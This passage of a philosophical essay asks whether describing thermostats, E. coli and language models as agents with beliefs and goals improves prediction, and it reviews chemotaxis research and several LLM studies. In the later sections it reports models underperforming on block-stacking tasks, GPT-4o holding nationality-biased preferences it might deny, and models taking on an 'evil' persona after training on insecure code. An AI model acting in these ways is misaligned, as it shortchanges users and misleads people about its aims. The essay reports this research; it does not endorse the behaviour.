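He then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a water tank or a train and have it still work. Eventually we can't imagine it working anywhere else, and Dennett thinks that we then say it has beliefs about heat and about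 this very room.

These additions also make the goal more useful for prediction. Suppose the improved thermostat has four ways of finding out that the room is cold and five ways of warming it. A list of reflexes that pairs every sign with every response has 20 entries. If each sign instead produces a belief that the room is cold, and that belief can produce any of the responses, we need only 4 + 5 = 9. But an engineer could describe the state in the middle as a flag that any of the sensors can raise, rather than as a belief, and that description would also have 9 entries.

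### Four heaters

We can put numbers on this problem with a much simpler improvement. Suppose a thermostat controls four heaters, any of which may be out of order. There are 16 combinations of working and broken heaters, and at least one heater works in 15 of them. A table that names a working heater for each of these 15 cases has to choose between two heaters in six cases, among three in four cases and among all four in one case. In the other four cases only one heater works. The table therefore takes

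6 × log₂ 2 + 4 × log₂ 3 + log₂ 4 ≈ 14.3 bits.

There are 20,736 such tables, and most of them are strange. One table might choose the oil heater when only oil and gas are working, but the gas heater when the electric one is working too. If we say instead that the thermostat uses the cheapest heater that works, we only have to list the heaters in order of price. There are 24 possible orders, so this takes about 4.6 bits, which is 9.8 fewer than the table takes, not counting the planner. With ten heaters, the table would take about 2,290 bits and the order about 22.

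Describing the thermostat as trying to save money loses its large apparent advantage when we compare it with a rule that doesn't mention money. An electrician could wire the thermostat to try the heaters in a fixed order and switch on the first one that works. To state this rule, we list the same heaters in the same order, which again takes 4.6 bits, and the rule makes the same prediction in every case.

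If prices change, describing the thermostat by its goal regains its advantage, but only over a rule that can't use the prices. Suppose the order changes ten times in a year and the thermostat always follows it. The electrician's rule then needs a new list each time, which adds about 46 bits in all, while someone who knows the goal can just look up the prices. A fair comparison would let the rule use the prices too. A rule that sorts the heaters by today's price and tries them in that order also keeps up with the changes, and it is hard to see how it differs from the goal of using the cheapest heater.

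So describing the thermostat as an agent saves 9.8 bits over a table, 46 bits over a fixed list and nothing over a rule that can read prices. A large saving over the table shows that the thermostat's choices follow some order, but a fixed list would produce that order just as a goal would.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

Biologists understand the wiring of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) almost as well as electricians understand a thermostat's. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes how it swims. Its flagella are long filaments that rotate like propellers. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run", typically for about a second. When some of them briefly reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell "tumbles" and ends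 up pointing in a new direction.

The cell can't steer towards a chemical. As Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains, it is also too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends before random jostling turns it round. It relies on memory instead, comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and it keeps running for longer if things have improved. Biologists call the resulting movement along a gradient chemotaxis. It depends on a short chain of reactions:

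1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, and this reduces the activity of an enzyme called CheA.
2. CheA normally activates a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them reverse. When CheA is less active, the cell tumbles less often.
3. Two slower enzymes add or remove methyl groups on the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity.

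The methyl groups take several seconds to adjust, so they reflect the concentration a short time ago. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues observed this in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) by holding cells in place and abruptly raising the concentration of an attractant by 10%. CheA activity dropped within a fraction of a second and recovered over about ten seconds. A swimming cell would therefore run for longer than usual after such a change, even if the new concentration were the same everywhere, so that no direction was better than any other.

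### What "it seeks food" predicts

We could skip the biochemistry and say that the bacterium wants food and will go where the food is. This works quite well. Colin and colleagues report that several studies found that, even among chemicals of the same class, bacteria were most strongly attracted to the ones they preferred to consume. Bacteria that have acquired the ability to digest a pollutant also seem to have evolved an attraction to it. We can therefore make a reasonable guess about what will attract a bacterium if we know what it eats. To predict the effect of a new chemical from the chain of reactions, we would also have to find out whether any receptor responds to it.

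*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reports that *E. coli* responds to about 50 attractants and repellents with only five types of sensor. If half of these chemicals attract the cell and half repel it, listing the cell's response to each takes about 50 bits. If we could predict the response correctly four times out of five by assuming that the cell seeks what is good for it, we would need only about 36 bits to record the exceptions, a saving of about 14 bits.

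The biochemical model predicts the cell's movement much better. *E. coli* responds to the relative change in concentration, so it climbs at a constant speed where the concentration rises exponentially. In a linear gradient it slows down as it climbs, because the same absolute increase is a smaller fraction of a higher concentration. We would not expect either pattern from the description "it wants food."

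The two descriptions conflict when a chemical attracts the cell without feeding it, or feeds it without attracting it. The biologist Julius Adler reported both kinds in 1969. The table uses four of his findings, as Egbert and colleagues list them.

| Adler's finding | If the cell seeks food | If the cell responds to its receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Some chemicals that the cell can't use attract it | Unexpected | Expected if a receptor binds them |
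| Some chemicals that it uses heavily don't attract it | Unexpected | Expected if no receptor binds them |
| Attractants with similar structures interfere with each other, but not with unrelated ones | Unexplained | Expected if they compete for one receptor |
| Some mutants ignore an attractant that they can still use | Unexpected | Expected if the mutation affects the receptor |

We could still attribute the goal to the cell by saying that it mistakes a useless chemical for food, but we would need a separate false belief for each useless attractant, or at least for each receptor. In contrast, one false belief explained six wrong turns by the delivery robot. The bacterium's belief would also have to persist however little the cell got from the chemical. On the standard account of *E. coli*, the state of the cell's metabolism has no short-term effect on its swimming, so the cell would keep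 swimming towards the chemical anyway.

Other bacteria fit the description of seeking food better. *Azospirillum brasilense* isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble a nutritious attractant but are useless to it. If experimenters stop the cell from metabolising one attractant, that chemical no longer attracts it, but others still do. Egbert and colleagues cite evidence that even *E. coli* responds to some chemicals, including oxygen, through their effect on its energy supply. They also mention conflicting results for glycerol, which *E. coli* can use. Adler found that it didn't attract the cells, but a later group saw them swim towards it at similar concentrations.

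But a bacterium that reliably finds food may follow a very short rule. Egbert and colleagues simulated cells that had no sensors. A cell became more likely to tumble as its metabolism made more of a certain product. Badly fed cells therefore kept running while well-fed ones tumbled more or less on the spot, so the cells gathered where the food was. Both "it wants food" and "it tumbles more when its metabolism is going well" predict where these cells will end up, but the second also predicts how they will get there.

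For other species, we would have to keep adjusting the goal. Colin and colleagues report that *Bacillus subtilis* seems to follow amino acids because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter, rather than for their immediate food value. *Pseudomonas syringae*, a plant pathogen, swims towards glycolate, acetate, propionate and pyruvate. *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* reports that this attraction only partly matched what the bacterium could use as a nutrient. More than twice as many cells swam into tubes of glycolate as into tubes of any of the other three chemicals. If we said that *B. subtilis* wants roots and *P. syringae* wants something else that glycolate indicates, we would be choosing each goal after seeing what attracted the cells.

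### Bennett's animal with tentacles

Bennett's imaginary water animal, which waves its tentacles whenever it detects chemical C, is not very different from *E. coli*. The bacterium responds to dozens of chemicals rather than one, but they all change the activity of CheA, which is a simpler way to group them than by the notion of food or safety. Adler's findings are also evidence against grouping them by that notion, because the bacterium doesn't respond to some foods and does respond to some useless chemicals. Its only response is to tumble more often or less often. So *E. coli* seems to fail the unity condition when it swims up a gradient.

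Bennett also uses his condition to decide *what* an animal wants. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. Bennett would credit it with the more sophisticated desire only if it also cried out when its companions could use the information in some other way. Similarly, to show that a bacterium wants food rather than aspartate, we would need cases in which food and aspartate were not the same thing and the bacterium's behaviour followed the food. *A. brasilense* passes this test better than *E. coli* does, since it is no longer attracted to an attractant that it is prevented from using.

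*E. coli* also has a slower way to get more food. Building and running flagella takes up to several percent of a cell's protein and energy. Colin and colleagues report that cells growing on a poor carbon source devote more resources to swimming, roughly in proportion to how much they would gain from finding a better source. Cells on a rich source put those resources into growth instead. A thermostat has nothing like this, and "it wants food" covers both the swimming and the shift in resources. But two mechanisms still make a short list, so attributing the goal doesn't shorten the description much. *Stentor*, a single-celled organism much larger than a bacterium, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order, which brings it closer to the versatile animal that Bennett had in mind.

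### How much the gradient tells us about the next tumble

Whether a description uses a goal or a rule to predict a cell from its surroundings, its accuracy is limited by how strongly the surroundings affect what the cell does. Biophysicists measure this effect with the transfer entropy rate. To calculate it, we predict the cell's next action from its past actions alone, and then from its past actions together with the chemical signals it has received. The rate is how much adding the signals reduces the log loss, in bits per second. A description that uses the signals can beat one that ignores them by more than this only if the one that ignores them makes poor use of the cell's past actions.

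Mattingly and colleagues measured the rate at which information about the gradient reaches CheA. The motors can't receive it any faster, because the steps after CheA can only lose information. In gradients where the concentration changes over millimetres to centimetres, the rate was about 0.01 bits per second. A run lasts about a second, and a cell would need about 1 bit per run to distinguish up from down before each tumble, so it gets about a hundredth of what it would need. At that rate, knowing the gradient can improve an observer's forecast of the cell's tumbles by at most about 36 bits an hour.

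Predictions over longer periods are much easier. In the shallowest gradient that Mattingly and colleagues used, cells drifted upwards at about 0.43 micrometres per second. From their measurements of how randomly the cells swim, we can estimate that a cell has about a 53% chance of being farther up the gradient after ten seconds and about a 91% chance after an hour. Knowing that the cell tends to climb reduces a forecaster's uncertainty by about 0.002 bits on the ten-second question and more than half a bit on the one-hour question. As with the stock trader, we can predict the bacterium's general course but not its details. But "it drifts up this gradient at 0.43 micrometres per second" gives the same forecasts and also how far the cell is likely to climb.

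#### Good use of very little information

Mattingly and colleagues also calculated the maximum speed at which a cell could climb with a given amount of information. That speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a cell with a quarter of the information could climb half as fast. *E. coli* reached 66% of the maximum, so an ideal cell could have climbed at the same speed with about 44% of the information.

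However, the cells acquire very little of the information available to them. Molecules of attractant arrive at a cell's surface at random, which limits how accurately any cell could sense a gradient. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues compared this limit with the information in CheA activity in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024). In very shallow gradients, the cells captured only about 1% of the information physically available, mainly because of noise in their signalling. This rose to about 10% in steeper gradients, where even a poor sensor can detect the gradient's direction. In simulations that Endres describes, a cell that used all the available information climbed a few times faster than a real one.

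If we followed Dennett's rule and assumed that *E. coli* believed every relevant truth within its reach, we would expect it to climb several times faster than it does. We can correct the prediction by saying that the cell has poor senses, as we did for the mouse with an unreliable nose, but then we have to measure how poor they are. Whether we count the cell's noisy signalling as part of its abilities also affects its score on the measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which compares a system's actual performance with what it would achieve by using its abilities fully. A cell without chemotaxis doesn't climb at all, so *E. coli* would score 0.66 if we counted the noisy signalling, and about 0.33 if we compared it with an ideal cell that climbed three times as fast.

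Bacteria may not be hindered much by capturing so little information. Endres cites a study of bacteria whose drift varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) describes conditions in which climbing speed doesn't depend on noise in the input, and argues that we should reinterpret the low figures for efficiency. The motors are probably not the bottleneck in weak gradients, where *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) found that the sensory side carried at most 0.04 bits, considerably less than the motor side could pass on.

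#### A common scale for bacteria, worms and flies

Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, measured how much information flows from the signal to the organism's actions, and from those actions to the signals it receives next. They used over 5,000 hours of tracks from *E. coli*, over 600 from the worm *C. elegans* and over 13 from fruit flies, along with simulated bacteria and an artificial agent trained by reward. A single formula combining the two flows predicted, to a first approximation, how well each navigated. For *E. coli*, the flows were again about 0.01 bits per second. Groups of cells could climb equally well with different balances between the two flows, so one can't infer how a cell navigates from its performance alone.

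This seems to offer a way to rank very different systems, though only by how closely their senses and movements affect each other. Chen and colleagues point out that the flow from signal to action can be infinite if the signal completely determines the action. A thermostat that always switched exactly when the reading crossed its setting would therefore score higher than every bacterium, worm and fly in the study.

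### Fitting a goal to the response

Theorists have also asked what goal the bacterium's response would serve. According to Colin and colleagues, one analysis found that *E. coli*'s response is a compromise between climbing quickly and staying near the top. The physicists Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola later showed that the response maximises the *minimum* amount of attractant the cell will collect, whatever the pattern of concentrations. For example, suppose one response collects 10 units in some surroundings and none in others, while another always collects at least 4. A cell with this goal would use the second response, even if the first did better on average.

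This goal predicts more than "it wants food" does, because we can derive from it how the cell should weigh recent concentrations against earlier ones. It is also far shorter than a table of responses to every possible history. But biologists had already measured the response, so the goal had to fit it. Celani and Vergassola were explaining why the response might have evolved. To calculate how much the goal helps prediction, we would also have to count the bits needed for the planner, then compare the total with the bits needed for the simple curve that Mattingly and colleagues fitted to the response. That curve rises quickly and decays slowly, and it takes only three numbers to specify.

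### Whether a bacterium is an agent

Some philosophers of biology count bacteria as agents because the best account of their behavior refers to what it achieves. For example, a bacterium swims up a sugar gradient to get to the sugar. On one version of this view, an agent is anything that can respond to the opportunities and dangers in its surroundings. This ability doesn't require thought and comes in degrees, so a bacterium is more than an automaton but isn't a cognitive agent like a person.

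Opponents reply that natural selection and the feedback mechanisms it produced already explain why bacteria find food. They also object that we can read too many goals into the same behaviour. Animals reliably die and reliably stay close to the ground, but nobody thinks they are pursuing these outcomes. The opponents are not persuaded that, because agency evolved gradually, it must extend down to bacteria. Birds' ability to fly evolved gradually too, but it doesn't help to say that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could already fly a little.

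Dretske's criterion also excludes *E. coli*, because the cell inherited the connection between its receptors and its motors instead of learning it. The methyl groups on its receptors change with experience, but this only resets its sensitivity, without the cell learning which chemicals to follow.

Requiring a predictive payoff answers the objection about too many goals. Saying that an animal wants to stay near the ground adds nothing to what gravity predicts, so this goal fails for the same reason as the lectern's. But "it seeks food" has a much stronger rival in natural selection. From the design stance, a bacterium does what helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, which also predicts that it will swim towards nutrients. This description predicts some mistakes too. Certain insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, as we would expect if selection had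 given them a cue that was reliable before there were cars. A useless chemical that resembles a nutrient could attract a bacterium in the same way. Where the two descriptions make the same predictions, describing the bacterium as an agent adds 0 bits, and the philosophers' disagreement is about which description explains more.

### What a score for a bacterium would need

It is unclear whether anyone has published an agent-against-device score for a bacterium. Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in a grid world, and Chen and colleagues had suitable tracks but didn't fit goals to them. Calculating a score would require records of when each cell ran and tumbled and what concentrations it met, as well as a list of goals and a list of rules, with weights fixed in advance.

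Both lists would have to account for how the cell ordinarily behaves. A typical cell in the 2021 experiments spent about 89% of its time running. A forecaster who knows only this loses about 0.5 bits each time we check whether the cell is running, compared with 1 bit for someone who assigns even odds. This saving is much larger than any the gradient provides, so if only one description included the 89% figure, it could predict better for that reason alone.

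More hours of tracking wouldn't help if the cells were always in a gradient of something they both sensed and ate, because "It wants food" and the receptor rule would both predict that they climb it. We would also need tracks from a gradient of an attractant they can sense but can't use. Someone who expected the cells to respond only to food would ignore that gradient when predicting their movement, while someone using the receptor rule could save up to 36 bits an hour, enough for odds of about 70 billion to one in the rule's favor. Single tracks in the 2021 experiments lasted about seven seconds on average, so an hour of data would require pooling roughly 500 of them.

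Those odds would count against food as the goal, but not against every goal. If the list of goals included reaching the attractant itself, the agent description could predict the same movements as the receptor rule, and neither would have a clear advantage, as with the thermostat. We could then block the cell's ability to use the attractant, as experimenters did with *A. brasilense*. If the cell stopped responding, that would be evidence that its goal was energy rather than the chemical. But the rule "tumble less when the energy supply is rising" would predict this too. To give the goal a clear advantage over such a rule, we would need a cell with many different ways of reaching its food, and a swimming *E. coli* can only run or tumble.

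## Language-model agents

A swimming *E. coli* can only run or tumble, but a language model can write any text. The model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To turn the model into an agent, developers have the program carry out any commands in the model's output, such as a request to open a file, and add the results to the text.

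Someone who has the network's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training, can calculate the exact probability of every possible next token, and no description can predict the model better on average. But Llama 3.1 70B, a modest model by current standards, has 70 billion weights, which take more than a trillion bits to state at 16 bits each. Like the rule and starting grid in the Game of Life, the weights are enough to make the best possible predictions, but the calculation is far too long for a person to work through.

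From the design stance, we can say much more briefly that the model continues text in the way it was trained to. Developers train a network on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. If we give it a patient's details, we can therefore expect something like the advice of a careful medical writer. But to predict whether it will recommend a test for this patient, we have to ask what such a writer would think of the patient's chances. We are then taking the intentional stance towards an imagined author, so this rival description still relies on beliefs and desires.

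Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They argue that even new text could inherit its meaning from human sources, but that the view is hard to reconcile with cases where a model uses a new name for a new thing. We could explain such cases by saying that the model has beliefs and intentions of its own.

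We also have reason to be wary of saying that a model "believes p and wants q". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review evidence that people ascribe minds very readily. In a classic study, viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of a few triangles and circles. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA thought it understood them because of fairly superficial cues in its language, and a more fluent chatbot could strengthen this illusion. Our impression that a model has beliefs is therefore weak evidence that it does, and we need a test that the attribution could fail.

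### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised such a test. They start from a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which is close to Dennett's. On this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

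The researchers gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case involved an unknown fact:

- In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the game cases, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown fact was whether a particular player was one.
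- In the scientific cases, it read about a social-science experiment, and the unknown fact was whether the average result would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision with stated stakes, at four levels and in three wordings:

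| Say yes if the probability is at least | Points won if the fact is true (1 lost if false) | Cost of wrongly saying no, relative to wrongly saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

The same decision is correct for all three wordings in each row. For example, a bet that wins 4 points with probability *p* and otherwise loses 1 is worth taking if 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 20%.

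Suppose a system had a single degree of belief about each patient and followed every instruction perfectly. Its answers to these 12 questions could form only five patterns, because they would depend only on where its degree of belief fell among the four thresholds. Recording which pattern occurred would take at most 2.3 bits, while recording 12 unrelated yes-or-no answers would take 12. Ascribing a belief to this system would save nearly 10 bits per case.

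Real models are less consistent, so Smolin and Wilder allow for noise. They assign each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model reports varies around *z*. For each yes-or-no question,

logit P(yes | *z*) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The researchers fit α and β separately for each question and require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. If α is 4.16 and β is 3, for example, the model says yes half the time when *z* is 0.2, 95% of the time when it is 0.4 and 8% of the time when it is 0.1.

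Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any 16 answers, for instance in its decimal digits. The hidden number would then be as uninformative as the trivial goal, which can encode any policy.

Smolin and Wilder used about 80% of the cases to fit the formulas and the rest to test them. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, estimating *z* from the decisions and predicting the other answers.

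### How well one number predicts

They measured success with the concordance index and R². The concordance index is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. R² is the proportion of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. It is 0 for a forecaster who always predicts the average answer to each question.

For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. A decision that goes each way half the time gives a rough idea of what this means in bits. A forecaster who is equally confident about every case and has an R² of 75% is right about 93% of the time and saves about 0.65 bits per decision compared with tossing a coin.

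The nine models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Less capable models generally did much worse. Their chance of saying yes rose only weakly and noisily with *z*, while the strongest models came closer to always saying yes above a threshold and no below it. The researchers left out cases where they couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama, so the results for weaker models may reflect their more orderly behaviour.

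Weaker models also treated equivalent questions differently. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief, but don't convert them into numbers or decisions consistently. Correcting for this takes extra bits, because an observer needs a separate threshold for each wording. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. The probability these models reported in answer to one question recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

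A model's answers might depend on both its belief and something else, such as how cautious the case makes it, so Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number per case. Separately, they replaced the formula with a more flexible curve. Neither change made much difference to predictions across all nine models and three domains. For highly capable models, decisions also contained little information about the true answer that was not captured by *z*.

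### A belief or a risk score

These results show a large gain over a forecaster who ignores the details of the case, but that is a weak baseline. We could instead describe the model as computing a risk score for each patient and answering yes when the score passes a cut-off. If the score is *z*, this description uses the same formula and makes the same predictions, so calling the score a belief adds 0 bits. The same difficulty arose with the improved thermostat, whose belief could be replaced by a flag.

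A more informative rival would predict the decisions directly from the patient's profile, without looking at the model's other answers. Each profile lists only 12 facts, including age, blood pressure and diabetes, so a short rule that adds points for each risk factor might predict the model's decisions quite well. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a Werewolf transcript, where suspicion may depend on who avoided a question or changed their vote. Predicting from the belief would probably have a larger advantage there, but Smolin and Wilder didn't test it against a similarly simple non-intentional rule.

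They also tested only beliefs. The questions stated what was at stake, so the observer didn't have to work out what the model wanted. Each question called for a single answer, while an agent working on a long task has to act on its beliefs many times and revise them.

### Trying less hard than possible

Researchers sometimes give a language model a goal and observe how well the model pursues it. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest tower they could from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the error, so an observer who assumed that the model's only goal was to build the tallest tower would expect it to measure every block repeatedly.

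Models took repeated measurements when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model took significantly fewer when measuring was one step in a larger task. In a task to build two towers of similar height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of its five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been wrong.

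Most of the eight models failed to use their abilities fully, by the researchers' measure. Even the highest scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall short on some tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly enough to close the gap between its performance and its abilities. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the scores themselves are out of date.

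The ranking of the models was more useful for prediction. It stayed roughly the same across four tasks and mostly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling. How hard a model tries at one task is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard it will try at another, at least when both tasks involve blocks.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how directed the models were towards the goal in the prompt. A model might also have acquired background goals in training, such as keeping its answers short. If a model had the goal of finishing quickly as well as the goal of building a tall tower, that would explain why it left out measurements. But we could be choosing the second goal to fit behaviour we have already seen, as we might with a bacterium that follows a useless chemical, so we would need to show that the goal also predicts what the model does in other situations.

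### Fitting a utility function to choices

Other researchers ask what models want when nobody gives them a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

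Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

A utility function can describe consistent choices in far fewer bits than a table of those choices. For 500 outcomes, the table takes 124,750 bits, one for each pair, while a complete ranking takes only about 3,800. If the ranking were right about 94% of the pairs, correcting the exceptions would take about 41,000 more bits, and the total would still be about 80,000 bits shorter than the table.

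Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models formed cycles (choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) less than 1% of the time. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

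We wouldn't have expected some of the fitted preferences from the design description. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny preferring either nationality if asked directly. We could predict the denial, but not the choices, from the description "it answers as a helpful assistant would."

The order of the options matters to this kind of prediction. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. Suppose a model chooses *x* 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. A utility function fitted to the combined results would predict 70% in both cases. Someone who also knew the effect of the order would reduce their uncertainty by about 0.24 bits per choice, using a rule about position that is unrelated to the model's preferences.

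#### More than one ranking

Order and wording don't explain all the inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, victims in moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed, they found more of these inconsistencies than any single ranking with random noise could produce.

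One proposal is that a model's choices may combine several consistent rankings. If a model used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The best single utility function would give all three items the same score and predict every choice no better than a coin toss. Someone who knew the three rankings would save only 0.08 bits per choice, because they still couldn't tell which ranking the model would use next.

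Several rankings often predicted new choices better than one did, though a single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with about 2.6 for people. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested are fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent.

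A model's numerical judgments are harder to keep consistent than its choices. If a model judges that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also judge that they would add $7 to swap the pen for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgments of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. But these judgments were about what another person wants, so they may be better evidence of the model's beliefs than of its own preferences.

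#### Wording that changes the choice

Models also choose differently depending on how someone describes the situation. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium option, with cues that suggested either pleasure or practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the cue suggested pleasure. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest.

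If a model's choices vary with the occasion, that doesn't necessarily count against ascribing preferences to it. People also choose differently when treating themselves, and a good utility function should allow for the occasion. When a model's choices change as we would expect a person's to, we can predict them from the intentional stance with little extra work. Changes caused by irrelevant details are a problem because we have to add a separate rule for each one.

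In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's favourite answers stabilised quickly over repeated questions and remained stable when the researchers changed the wording or order. But the models disagreed considerably with each other, even about their top choices, so an observer would need a separate set of preferences for each model. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, though they studied different kinds of outcome.

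In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that because language models work by predicting the next word, their probabilities are guaranteed to be incoherent and their preferences to form cycles. Someone could therefore exploit them with a series of bets. For example, a model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5 would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so would lose ten cents either way. This is a serious objection if agents have to be ideally rational, but as with Stich's lemonade seller, an imperfect reasoner can still be much easier to predict if we know what it believes and wants.

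### What the belief belongs to

When we say that "it" believes a patient is ill, we have to decide what "it" is. The same network may be running in thousands of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates:

- **The model** is the network with its weights, whichever conversation it is in.
- **A physical instance** is a particular piece of hardware running the network. One conversation may move between data centres, and one processor may serve many conversations.
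- **A virtual instance** is the network as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **A thread** is a whole conversation, even if the company switches from one model to another partway through.
- **A persona** is a character that the network adopts, such as the helpful assistant.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman would look for whatever we can predict well by ascribing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They don't think this works for the model as a whole, because it behaves so differently in different conversations. The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the virtual instance and two views based on personas.

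To test part of this question, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which reasoning it had just written. To predict a model's decision about a player in the game Werewolf, it therefore generally helps to have its other answers from the same conversation. But answers that followed different reasoning were usually still useful, which suggests that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs.

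We may be able to ascribe some beliefs to the model and others to individual conversations. A model will probably name the same capital of Australia in every conversation, so we can ascribe that belief once, to the model. But its suspicion of a particular player in a game may differ between conversations, and averaging these suspicions would make our predictions worse. By the standard of description length, we should ascribe each belief at the broadest level where correcting the extra errors doesn't lengthen the description more than avoiding repetition shortens it.

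Attributing a persona to a model can save bits in the same way. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which researchers trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Instead of listing these changes one by one, we could say that the model has adopted an "evil" persona. That one persona accounts for many kinds of behaviour, much as the delivery robot's belief that a road was closed accounted for six wrong turns.

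Other parts of the dispute make no difference to prediction. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he considers too little for a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward a great deal of internal information about earlier tokens. Llama 3 70B has 64,000 separate channels for this by the 101st token. But a computer could recalculate all this information from the transcript and the weights, so an observer with both would make the same predictions whichever side was right.

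### Reflexes, roles and lies

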